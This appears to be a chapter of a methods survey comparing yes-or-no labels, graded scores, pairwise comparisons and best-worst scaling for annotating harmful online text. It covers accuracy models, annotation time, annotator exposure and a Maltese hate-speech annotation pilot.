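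*Perspective API*, from the Qatari computing institute QCRI, describes an AI safety test that interprets the classifier's scores correctly. The test marks a response as unsafe if any score is above 0.5, which it explains as more than half of readers perceiving the problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, rescaled the classifier's scores to the range 1–7 and found that they were 0.82 points lower than people's toxicity ratings of the sentences. They concluded that the classifier underrates toxicity, but some of the gap may arise because its scores estimate how many people would object, while the ratings measure how strongly people object.

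## When do comparisons measure harm more accurately than separate labels?

Vote shares and graded scores depend on how strict the annotators are, while comparisons do not. But each comparison shows only which comment is worse, not by how much. Scores built from many comparisons can be more or less accurate than separate labels, depending on how noisy each kind of judgement is and why the annotators disagree.

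### How comparisons become scores

The usual models assume that people pick the worse of two items more reliably the further apart the items are in severity. If the severities are V₁ and V₂, the probability that an annotator picks the first item is

F((V₁ − V₂) / σ),

where σ is the amount of noise in a comparison and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the Thurstone model, from 1927, F is the cumulative normal curve. In the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The two give almost the same results in practice.

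Suppose annotators pick a threat over an insult as more harmful in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the insult over a crude joke in another 15 of 20. The odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so annotators should pick the threat over the joke with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. With more items and inconsistent answers, a computer searches for the severity scores that make the observed choices most probable.

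The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every comparison. If items A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

and A's new rating is R_A + k(S_A − E_A). S_A is 1 if the annotator picks A as more harmful, 0 if they pick B and 0.5 for a tie, while k limits how far one result can move a rating. (Narimanzadeh and colleagues print this formula with the two ratings swapped, which would make the favourite the expected loser.)

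If two comments both start at 0 and k = 32, the expected result is 0.5. When an annotator judges A more harmful, A rises by 32 × 0.5 = 16 points to +16 and B falls to −16. A's expected result in a rematch is then about 0.55, so if B wins, A loses 17.5 points and ends at −1.5, with B at +1.5. Each comment has won once, but B is ahead because its win came last. To remove this effect of order, Narimanzadeh and colleagues run through the whole set of comparisons repeatedly, in random order, until the ratings settle.

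Best-worst scaling needs only a count, as with the Italian tweets. An item's score is the share of times annotators chose it as "most harmful" minus the share of times they chose it as "least harmful". Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, cite earlier evidence that this count gives results similar to those of more elaborate models. The sets must be varied, because an insult that always appears beside three threats will look harmless.

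The choice of pairs matters for the other methods too. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analysed how error depends on which items are compared. If no comparisons link two groups of items, directly or through other items, no model can put them on one scale. If each item is compared only with its neighbours in a long line, errors accumulate along the line. With d items and n comparisons, the worst-case total squared error then grows at least as fast as d³/n, compared with d²/n when every pair is compared equally often. Someone who compares comments only within daily batches, with a single pair linking each day to the next, will therefore get poor estimates of whether Tuesday's comments were more harmful than Monday's.

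### Less information, but often less noise

The argument that scores must be at least as good as comparisons assumes that people compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. It relies on the fact that anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, but cannot turn one comparison back into scores.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption with seven tasks on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to compare pairs. They converted the numbers into comparisons and added up the errors, counting a tie as half an error. The 2015 paper reports the same tasks, but some of its figures differ.

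| Task | Error when comparing, 2014 | Error when scoring, 2014 | Error when comparing, 2015 | Error when scoring, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
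| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

People who compared items directly usually made fewer errors than people who judged them separately. But the largest gap in the 2014 paper, for distances between cities, nearly disappears in the 2015 paper. The last two tasks are the most like judging harm. They have no correct answers, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing has only a small advantage on these tasks, and in the 2015 figures for taglines, people who compared disagreed more often than people who judged separately.

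Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed six of these tasks in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, using 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons converted from scores. The two sets differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.003). When people compare two items directly, they therefore do something other than score each one mentally and subtract, although the test does not show which method is more accurate.

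Two studies found a clearer advantage for comparisons in matters of taste. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by score and by comparison, on five qualities in three categories of painting. In nearly all of the 15 combinations, the experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which fits the researchers' view that comparing helps most where the scoring instructions are vague. If they are right, a loosely defined concept such as ableism should benefit more than a count of slurs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and left out pairs with tied ratings, which should have helped the ratings, but agreement was still higher for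 direct comparisons. Both groups were small, and neither judged harm.

Lower noise in each judgement does not settle the matter, because a comparison also carries less information. In Shah and colleagues' model, a score is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reveals only which of two true values is larger, after noise with standard deviation σ has disturbed the difference. For the same number of judgements, comparisons have the lower worst-case error if

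b_u σ² < σ_c²,

and scores have the lower worst-case error if b_ℓ σ² > σ_c². The multipliers b_u and b_ℓ depend on the comparison noise and the range of true values, but not on how many items or judgements there are. A researcher can therefore measure the noise in a small pilot and expect the answer to hold for the full project.

But the multipliers are too far apart to decide most real cases. With the constants in the 2014 paper, the guarantee for comparisons requires scores to be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, and the guarantee for scores requires scores to have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. A rougher but more useful calculation assumes that the items are close in severity relative to the noise and that annotators compare every pair equally often. Comparisons are then more accurate when their noise, σ, is below about 1.13 times the noise in scores,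 σ_c. Someone who scored both items mentally and subtracted would combine two errors and have σ = 1.41σ_c, which is above that limit. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only if people are at least 20% more precise when they see two items side by side than when they score them separately. The requirement is stricter for items that are far apart, because everyone gives the same answer and the answers don't show how large the gap is.

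Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three of the tasks, using five randomly chosen people per method and repeating the draw 100 times. Comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons gave a more accurate order of the items in all three tasks. The researchers recommend trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known. Nobody knows the true severity of a pitying remark, so for harm the closest substitute is the average view of a much larger panel.

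### Why varied thresholds favour comparisons

Comparisons also avoid the noise that differences in annotators' thresholds add to yes-or-no labels. If perceptions scatter by p and thresholds by t, as before, the noise in a yes-or-no label is √(p² + t²). A comparison involves two perceptions and no threshold, so its noise is p√2, but it also provides information about two items, which makes up for the noise from the second perception. For items close to one another and to the average threshold, the squared error after a given number of judgements is proportional to p² for comparisons and to p² + t² for yes-or-no labels. The two methods are therefore equally accurate if everyone has the same threshold, but yes-or-no labels need twice as many judgements if thresholds vary as much as perceptions do.

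Narimanzadeh and colleagues explored this in a simulation with 512 items and 100 annotators. The items' true severities were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every item above 0 counted as positive (or "harmful", when applied to harm). The annotators' thresholds for answering yes were also centred on 0. In one condition, three annotators answered yes or no for each item and the majority decided its label. In the other, annotators compared random pairs, the Elo system turned their answers into ratings, and every item rated above 0 was labelled positive. The researchers used F1 scores to measure how well each set of labels matched the true ones, and changed one source of disagreement at a time.

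The more the thresholds varied, the better comparisons did relative to majority votes. When thresholds varied as widely as the items' severities, comparisons were more accurate even with equal numbers of judgements, and they kept a slightly smaller lead when each item had more than three votes. When the researchers instead made perceptions more varied, or had some annotators answer at random, the two methods were about equally accurate for equal numbers of judgements. Comparisons were more accurate only when there were more of them than votes. That advantage comes partly from the extra judgements, since the number of votes stayed at three per item while the number of comparisons grew.

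The simulated annotators could also call two items equal if the difference they perceived was below a set limit. Raising the limit to 0.8 improved accuracy, because a tie indicates that two items are similar and pulls their ratings together, but raising it further reduced accuracy. With a limit of 2, an annotator would usually call an item at the 20th percentile equal to one at the 80th. Real annotators should probably have a "same" button too, as long as they don't use it to avoid thinking.

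Narimanzadeh and colleagues also gave half of the items an irrelevant feature, such as the race of the person in a profile photo, that made annotators perceive them as less severe. Both methods reproduced this bias, but the comparison labels showed much less of it on the affected items. The researchers attribute the difference to majority voting, which discards minority opinions. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. With the weights they used, the feature lowers perceived severity by 0.78 on average, so the average over all items falls by 0.39. Because Elo ratings always average 0, the cut-off falls by the same amount. The affected items are then only 0.39 too low relative to the cut-off, but the others are 0.39 too high, so the unfair gap between the two groups is still 0.78. The researchers measured bias only on the items with the feature, so their figure does not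 include the bias on the others.

Another limitation of the simulation is that exactly half of its items are expected to be positive. Because Elo scores have a fixed average, a cut-off at 0 also marks about half as positive, which happens to be the right share. In a more typical collection of 1,000 comments, 100 might be harmful. Even a perfect ranking, cut in the middle, would label 500 comments harmful and be wrong about 400 of them, for an F1 of only 0.33. Yes-or-no labels don't have this problem because annotators apply their own thresholds.

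The researchers did not test the accuracy advantage on human labels. They collected real comparisons of how much disagreement there was in 41 Twitter conversations about climate change, but used them to study how many comparisons a project needs. Nobody labelled the same conversations with yes or no, and the benchmark was the ranking from the full set of comparisons. The simulation therefore shows what follows if people behave as the model assumes. We still don't know how much real annotators' thresholds vary compared with how much their perceptions vary, and the answer probably differs between a trained team and a crowd.

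### The most and least harmful of four

Kiritchenko and Mohammad provide the best-known evidence for using best-worst scaling instead of ratings, though they studied sentiment, not harm. Crowd workers rated how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4, with 20 ratings per term. In the best-worst scaling tasks, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. The researchers collected the same number of answers by each method, counting a choice from a set of four as one answer.

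They then split the answers randomly in half, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. This split-half reliability shows how similar the scores would be if someone repeated the project. It was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the ratings. Best-worst scaling also reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The ratings were less reliable partly because individuals were inconsistent. When the same person rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, and they differed more often when more time had passed between them.

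The result depends on how one counts the work. Under best-worst scaling, each term appeared in eight sets and ten people judged each set, so people considered each term 80 times, compared with 20 times under the rating scale. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four times as many ratings would raise their reliability from 0.95 to about 0.99. If judging a set of four takes as much effort as four ratings, the overall advantage of best-worst scaling disappears.

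Best-worst scaling is still more reliable than ratings for difficult phrases. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", its reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings. Quadrupling the number of ratings would raise their reliability to only about 0.45. Much subtle hostility, like these phrases, depends on how words combine, so this result may be more relevant to harm than the overall one. However, higher reliability doesn't show that best-worst scaling is more accurate. The two methods' scores for these 83 phrases were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and there is no independent measure of sentiment to show which scores are better.

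*Ruddit* used best-worst scaling to score the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people in the United States judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. Split-half reliability was 0.88 for the scores and 0.86 for their rank order. That is lower than for the sentiment terms but high for offensiveness, on which individual annotators often agree little. The researchers note that disagreement over two similar comments is useful because it gives them similar scores. They also expect desensitisation to affect comparisons less. A person who has read many insults may stop calling the mild ones offensive but can still tell which are worse. The project shows that comparisons can produce a repeatable scale of offensiveness, but it did not collect ratings of the same comments, so it cannot show whether ratings would have been worse.

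Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*. They studied bias in messages that praise a colleague, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Four trained linguists marked the kinds of bias, if any, in each of 227 sentences. They then used best-worst scaling to judge how strong the bias was in the 107 sentences that at least one of them had marked as biased. The split-half reliability of these judgements was 0.84.

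The share of linguists who had marked a sentence as biased correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst score. Glenn and colleagues conclude that ordinary labels can recover the benefits of best-worst scaling if researchers keep every annotator's answer instead of only the majority's. That somewhat overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. But the vote share came from only four people, so it could take just four values among these sentences, and a larger panel might have matched the best-worst scores more closely. In this case, the sentences that more people marked as biased were generally also judged more strongly biased. That won't always hold, since a few people may recognise a veiled threat that everyone else misses.

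Rare harm was a bigger problem. In a larger collection from the same company, 452 of 4,224 sentences (about 11%) contained bias. About 64% of random sets of four from such a collection would contain no biased sentence, and only 6% would contain two or more, so annotators would mostly be choosing the most biased of four harmless sentences. Glenn and colleagues sensibly avoided this by using ordinary labels as a filter, but any harm that all the annotators miss at that stage never reaches the comparisons. *Ruddit* instead selected two-thirds of its comments for strongly negative or emotionally charged words. This makes the comparisons more informative, but the distribution of scores does not describe Reddit as a whole.

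Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models make the comparisons instead of human annotators in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. They wanted to predict how harmful a particular person would find a request to an AI system, and used the prompts and the 100 annotators of the *PluriHarms* benchmark. Five language models read a request together with a profile of the person. They compared it with other requests for the same person and with the same request for other people, and voted on each pair. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings and trained a smaller model on them.

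After training on AI judges' comparisons, the smaller model predicted people's ratings with an average error of 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model trained on human ratings had an average error of 0.164. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the AI judges' comparisons were nearly as good a source of training data as the human ratings. This is only weak evidence about human comparisons, because AI judges may find comparing easier or harder than people do. The result also doesn't show whether scores from AI judges would have worked as well.

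### When two items are nearly equal

When two items are similarly harmful, annotators choose between them almost at random. If each annotator independently picks the worse item with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 82% for q = 0.9 but 52% for q = 0.6, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. In the Thurstone model, q is 0.6 when the gap in harm between the items is a quarter of the noise σ, and 0.9 when the gap is about 1.3σ. Low agreement on comparisons can therefore result from similar items rather than careless annotators.

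Crowd workers who compared taglines in the 2015 paper disagreed 44% of the time. By the same arithmetic, each worker would have picked the more popular tagline only about 67% of the time if all the pairs had been equally hard.

Adding annotators makes the ranking of a close pair more reliable, but only slowly. With q = 0.6, a majority of five gets the order right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 gets it right 85% of the time. The extra annotation often isn't worth the effort, because it rarely matters which of two almost equally severe insults ranks higher, and a model that gives them almost the same score is correct. The order matters more when the pair is near a cut-off, or when the aim is to tell two similar AI systems apart.

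An even split can also hide a real difference of opinion. If half of the annotators consistently find slurs worse than veiled threats and the other half find the opposite, the model scores the two as equally harmful, even though every annotator is certain that one is worse.

With three items, a group's choices may not form an order. Suppose Ana ranks a threat as most harmful, then a slur, then a pitying remark. Ben's order is slur, pity, threat, and Cleo's is pity, threat, slur. Two of the three consider the threat worse than the slur, two consider the slur worse than the pity, and two consider the pity worse than the threat. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models assume a single scale, so they would give all three items the same score. Rastogi and colleagues describe less restrictive models, but most of these still assume some underlying order. A researcher can look for such cycles in the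 data, or fit the model separately for different groups of annotators and check whether the scores match.

### Where harm begins

Comparisons alone cannot show whether anything is harmful, however many annotators make. Annotators could rank a hundred friendly greetings or a hundred death threats from least to most harmful, and neither ranking would show whether the items in it were harmful. The models have the same limitation because they use only differences between severities, so adding 5 to every item's severity changes none of the predictions. To get definite numbers, Shah and colleagues require the severities to add up to 0, and the Elo system keeps the average rating where it started. Zero then means "average for this collection" rather than "harmless".

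Best-worst scores therefore have no fixed meaning outside the collection that produced them, as Glenn and colleagues point out. Scores for messages added later cannot be compared directly with the old ones, because the new sets may contain milder or harsher material. The researchers would annotate the combined collection from scratch. The same problem arises when annotators compare each of two AI systems' outputs only with other outputs from the same system. Both systems will average 0, even if one is polite and the other abusive.

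Researchers sometimes fix the ends of the scale by assumption. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), annotators used best-worst scaling to judge how intense the praise in a sentence was. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 1 to 7 to compare them with ratings by language models. This preserves the order and relative distances, but no annotator had decided what a 1 or a 7 meant. Shi and colleagues similarly mapped their lowest Elo rating to 0 and their highest to 9 for training. This is reasonable for *PluriHarms*, whose prompts run from harmless to extremely harmful. In a collection of mild complaints, the same step would give the rudest complaint the highest possible score.

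A better solution is to include anchor items, whose position people have already agreed on. Suppose a panel has decided that a comment is barely harmful enough to count. If annotators compare other comments with it during the normal task, its rating becomes the cut-off. A comment rated 100 Elo points above the anchor should be judged worse than it 64% of the time. Several anchors are safer than one, since annotators may read a single comment in an unexpected way. Anchors can also link collections if some old items appear among the new ones, because the model can then place both collections on one scale without repeating all the earlier comparisons.

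Alternatively, annotators can answer a yes-or-no question about a sample of items from across the scale, and the researcher can find the score at which half of the annotators say yes. In the model of severity and thresholds, this score is the annotators' average threshold. The sample needs enough items near the threshold, because answers about clear cases, such as greetings and death threats, do little to locate it.

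Either way, someone has to bring back the threshold that comparisons removed, by deciding which comment is barely harmful or whose yes-or-no answers set the cut-off. People who agree on the whole ranking may still disagree about that decision, and it can matter a great deal, as it did for the Italian tweets. But comparisons confine the disagreement to one explicit choice, which others can change without collecting new data. *Ruddit* publishes its scores without a cut-off so that a children's forum and a political debate site can each choose their own.

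## How much work does each scheme ask of annotators?

Building a ranking takes a lot of annotators' time, although anyone can move the cut-off on a published ranking without further annotation. The time needed depends on how long each judgement takes, how many judgements each item needs and how much training the annotators get. Harmful material can also distress annotators, so the number of times they read it matters as well as the hours they work.

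### Reading time and decision time

Studies that timed both scores and comparisons disagree about which is faster. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees to judge how well web pages answered search queries. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) gave crowd workers a similar task. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports timings for captioned images, and *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports them for paintings.

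| Material | Annotators | Seconds per score | Seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (medians) | 6 experienced judges | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Web pages (means) | crowd workers | 24.2 | 34.2 |
| Captioned images (means) | 8 participants | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Paintings (means) | 5 participants | 27.3 | 10.7 |

Much of the disagreement over which scheme is faster comes from reading time. If an item takes r seconds to read, scoring it takes r + s seconds, where s is the time spent deciding on a score. Comparing two unfamiliar items takes 2r + c seconds, where c is the time spent choosing between them. Comparing is therefore faster only if r is smaller than s − c. Hui and Berberich timed reading and deciding separately. Their workers decided 0.8 seconds faster when comparing (1.8 seconds) than when grading (2.6 seconds). But they spent over 20 seconds reading a page to grade it, and over 30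 seconds reading two pages to compare them.

Carterette and colleagues' judges usually had only one new page to read per comparison, because the page they preferred stayed on the screen and a new one replaced the other. To check whether this explained why comparisons were faster, the researchers looked only at judgements in which a page appeared for the first time. Comparisons were still faster, with a median of 3.9 seconds against 6.3 seconds for grades. But the other page was usually familiar in those comparisons too, so the check doesn't show how long it would take to compare two new pages.

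Annotators can read a one-line insult in a second or two, so comparing two insults may be quicker than deciding between a 2 and a 3. With a sentence about autism, they may have to work out who is speaking and to whom, and a comparison doubles that work. This would explain why comparisons took twice as long as labels in the six-annotator study. Paintings are quick to look at but hard to score, which fits the large time saving in the table. Some of that saving may not be real, because participants scored each painting for both beauty and liking, and the paper gives the same time for both, so 27.3 seconds may cover two scores. The small saving for captions is also unreliable, since three of the eight participants were slower at comparing two captioned images than at rating one.

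Comparisons can reduce how much annotators have to read when the items share a context. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators marked errors in machine translations. Their average time per item fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds when they saw three translations of the same document together, presumably in part because they had to read the original only once. Comparing two AI responses to the same prompt reduces reading in a similar way, but comparing two unrelated comments doesn't.

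In Shah and colleagues' 2015 paper, people finished the comparison version of all seven crowdsourcing tasks sooner, but they may have made fewer judgments in it. When they judged ages from photographs, for example, the median time for the whole task was 31 seconds for comparing and 70 for guessing. Shah and colleagues explain in their 2014 paper that the comparison version presented the questions in pairs. If each of the ten photographs appeared in one pair, people made five comparisons or ten guesses, which works out at 6.2 seconds per comparison and 7 per guess. For the ten advertising taglines, the same arithmetic gives 50 seconds per comparison and 34 per score, so each comparison would be slower.

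Other reported savings come from asking for less detail. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that lawyers took less than half as long to choose the better of two AI-written legal documents as to score one against a detailed rubric. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking and classifying errors. Giving a single overall score would also avoid most of that work, so neither result shows that comparing is quicker than simple scoring.

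Yes-or-no labels took about half as long as scores in the Italian hate speech study. Among very fine scales, the exact format may matter less. In *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), judgements took 50 to 100 seconds, and the difference between using a slider from 0 to 100 and typing a number in a box was only about 5 seconds. Annotators' speeds can differ by a larger proportion than that. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), trained raters answered yes or no to whether conversations met the criteria of an educational rubric. One rater's median time was 2.6 seconds and another's was 6.5 seconds.

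### How many comparisons are enough?

A set of N items contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten comments make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. Hui and Berberich collected judgements on every pair among 12 pages for each of 12 queries. They paid the same amount per page read for comparisons and grades, but the comparisons cost $62.10 and the grades $9.36. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), participants also judged every pair, and they spent more time on this than on the other methods, although each question was quick to answer.

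Annotators can skip most pairs if their choices form a consistent order, because the result of a skipped pair then follows from earlier answers. A sorting procedure that uses those answers to choose each new pair needs roughly N log₂ N comparisons, or about 10,000 for 1,000 items. Carterette and colleagues found that over 99% of triples were consistent when the same person judged all three pairs. In Hui and Berberich's study, where different workers judged different pairs, 96% of triples were consistent, but only 75% were when workers could also call two pages equal. A may seem equal to B, and B to C, while A is noticeably worse than C, so a "same" button makes sorting less reliable, even though it can improve Elo ratings.

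Carterette and colleagues also gave their judges a "Bad" button for irrelevant pages and spam. A page marked "Bad" never appeared again, and the researchers ranked it below all the others. For 15 pages, sorting and the button together cut the number of judgements from 105 to about 40. In a collection of mostly harmless comments, a "harmless" button could reduce the number even further, but annotators would again differ in where they set the threshold for harm.

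Researchers can also choose a sample of pairs in advance. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes a procedure that needs fewer than seven comparisons per document, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of documents.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues used their 41 Twitter conversations to test how many random comparisons a project needs. Two crowd workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs, choosing the conversation with more disagreement or calling the two equal. No worker could judge more than 50 pairs. At 20 cents each, the 1,640 answers cost $328 in pay. The researchers expected a comparison to take about a minute. The median was 44.5 seconds for eight workers who reviewed the task online, but they were only some of those who took part.

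The researchers calculated Elo ratings from all the answers and used them to divide the conversations into more and less controversial halves. They then tried smaller sets of conversations and random samples of the comparisons, and checked how well the resulting labels matched those from the full data. For accuracy to stay the same, the number of comparisons had to grow in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of conversations. Their simulations showed the same growth.

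This rule only describes how the number of comparisons grows with the number of items, so a researcher still needs a pilot to find how many comparisons a small set requires. If 200 comparisons were enough for 41 items, 1,000 items would need about 9,100, or nine per item instead of five. But the real data cover at most 41 items, too few to tell N log N from slightly faster or slower growth, so an estimate for 1,000 items depends heavily on the simulations.

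Another option is to compare every comment with the same central one. According to Shah and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case error of this "star" design grows at the same rate as when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Annotators also soon memorize the central comment, which saves reading. They are in effect answering a yes-or-no question with a shared threshold, "Is this worse than the central comment?" But as with a single anchor item, every score depends on how people read one comment.

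### A budget for 1,000 comments

Suppose reading a comment takes 10 seconds, and deciding takes another 2 seconds for a yes or no, 3 for a score, 2 for a comparison, and 6 for picking the most and least harmful of four comments. The decision times for scores and comparisons are close to Hui and Berberich's, and the other two decision times are guesses.

Each comment gets three yes-or-no votes or three scores. One version of the pairwise scheme uses 3,000 random pairs, to match the number of votes, and the other uses 10,000, roughly N log₂ N for N = 1,000 comments. Best-worst scaling uses 1,500 sets of four comments, and two annotators judge each set. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentiment study, a design of the same size relative to the number of terms was as reliable as ten ratings per term.

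| Scheme | Judgements | Readings | Hours (10 seconds per reading) | Hours (1 second per reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes-or-no votes per comment | 3,000 | 3,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Three graded scores per comment | 3,000 | 3,000 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Random comparisons, small set | 3,000 | 6,000 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
| Random comparisons, large set | 10,000 | 20,000 | 61.1 | 11.1 |
| Best-worst sets of four | 3,000 | 12,000 | 38.3 | 8.3 |

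Four of the schemes involve 3,000 judgements, but the amount of reading differs by up to a factor of four. With very short comments, 3,000 comparisons take no longer than 3,000 scores. Best-worst scaling requires more reading than the votes, but each answer ranks five pairs of comments, so 3,000 answers give 15,000 pairwise results. This is more than the large set of comparisons gives, and it takes less time.

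The ranking of the schemes depends on the assumptions. If scores take twice as long as yes-or-no labels, as in the Italian study, they take 20 hours, longer than the small set of comparisons. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* budgets 38 hours for rating 1,000 paintings five times each and 15 hours for the same number of comparisons. Comparing was so much quicker in that study that even twice as many comparisons would take only 30 hours.

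### Training and discussion

Detailed criteria can add hours of training and labelling. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two annotators labelled toxic language without detailed criteria in 4 and 4.5 hours. With criteria, two annotators trained for 5 hours each and then labelled for 7 and 8 hours. They had to highlight and classify each aggressive expression, so the extra time also produced more detailed labels. They rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4 out of 5, compared with 2 and 3 without criteria.

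If three annotators trained for five hours each before they voted on the 1,000 comments, they would spend 15 hours on training and 10 on labelling. The same training would add little to the 1,000 hours needed to label 100,000 comments. But discussion can continue throughout a project. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which covers harm and support directed at people in online media, researchers hired four annotators for eight weeks at about 20 hours a week each, roughly 640 hours in total. The annotators met with the researchers to refine definitions and work through difficult cases.

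Comparisons should need less training than scores or yes-or-no labels, because annotators don't have to agree on a threshold. Annotators may still need training in what counts as harm.

### Repeated exposure to harmful material

If 100 of the 1,000 comments are harmful, annotators read harmful material 300 times with three votes per comment, 1,200 times with the best-worst sets and 2,000 times with the large set of comparisons. Hiring more annotators spreads these readings over more people but doesn't reduce the total.

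Annotators can be exposed to harmful content for many hours. For *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of toxic speech in Mandarin, 11 annotators worked about 900 hours over a month and a half, an average of 82 hours each. The researchers warned them about uncomfortable content and let them quit at any time. For *Directed Social Regard*, the researchers obtained separate ethics approvals because the texts might harm annotators' mental health. These precautions show that researchers take the risk seriously, but not how much distress the work causes or whether the labelling scheme affects it.

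The number of times annotators read a text is only a rough guide to their distress. With binary labels, an annotator can answer yes at the first slur and stop reading, while a score or a comparison may require close attention to how bad the text is. Repeated reading may also make a threat more or less disturbing. Researchers could measure each scheme's effect by randomly assigning annotators to schemes and tracking their distress during and after the work.

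Evidence on fatigue is also weak. The painting study excluded participants who gave the same answer throughout, and it reports 50% lower disengagement for comparisons, but that figure reflects one participant out of seven for comparisons and two out of seven for ratings. Song and colleagues found that translators who saw two translations side by side agreed most on the shortest passages, and suggest that longer ones increase mental effort. Comparing two long AI responses may be tiring for the same reason.

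Some design choices can limit annotators' repeated exposure to harmful comments. If a harm study copied Carterette and colleagues' interface, the more harmful comment would stay on the screen after each choice until a worse one appeared. Keeping the milder comment instead would save just as much reading. A button for unmistakably severe comments could also remove them after one viewing, as the "Bad" button did for useless pages, and the researcher would lose only the order among the worst comments.

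## Can yes-or-no questions be combined into a finer measure?

When reading takes most of an annotator's time, it makes sense to get several answers from each reading. For the comment about the manager who uses a wheelchair, a researcher might ask "Does it question her competence?", "Is that because of her disability?", "Does it call for her removal?" and "Does it threaten her?" An annotator who answers yes, yes, no and no gives more information than the label "ableist" would, without having to choose a number on a scale. Four questions allow 16 patterns of answers, or five levels if the researcher only counts the yeses. If the questions run from mild to severe, they amount to a graded scale with a description at each step. The hidden scoring rule in the six-annotator study of autism was one attempt at this.

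### A pilot in Malta

In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues argue that researchers should avoid asking whether a text is hate speech, because people have different thresholds for using the term. They designed narrower questions for MaNeCo, a collection of over 2.5 million reader comments from the Times of Malta.

The annotator first decides whether a comment expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. If it is negative, the annotator says whether the target is a group or an individual, whether an individual is targeted for belonging to a group, and which group it is. The annotator then ticks every way the comment expresses the attitude, from a list of seven: derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If the comment makes a suggestion, the annotator also says whether it calls for violence. Each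 box on the list works like a yes-or-no question, though some of the other questions have more than two possible answers.

The pilot had 24 participants, mostly academics and students, in two groups of 12 with a similar mix of ages and genders. Both groups saw the same 15 comments from an earlier Maltese project. Three incited violence against migrants, three discriminated against them without incitement, three were negative about someone else, three were positive about migrants and three were ambiguous. One group labelled each comment as hate speech or not, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code, and the other group answered the new questions.

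To compare the groups, the researchers reduced the second group's answers to the same two classes. A comment counted as hate speech if the annotator had marked it as negative, aimed at a minority or its members, and containing a suggestion or a threat. The researchers' rule therefore set the threshold, rather than each annotator's own idea of where hate speech begins.

| | Single hate speech question | Several questions |
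|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as published | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as published | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The paper seems to have swapped the two kappas. With two classes, Randolph's kappa assumes chance agreement is 50%, so it must be 2 × 0.768 − 1 = 0.54 for the first group and 2 × 0.846 − 1 = 0.69 for the second. Fleiss' kappa would then be 0.48 for the first group and 0.58 for the second, a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.15.

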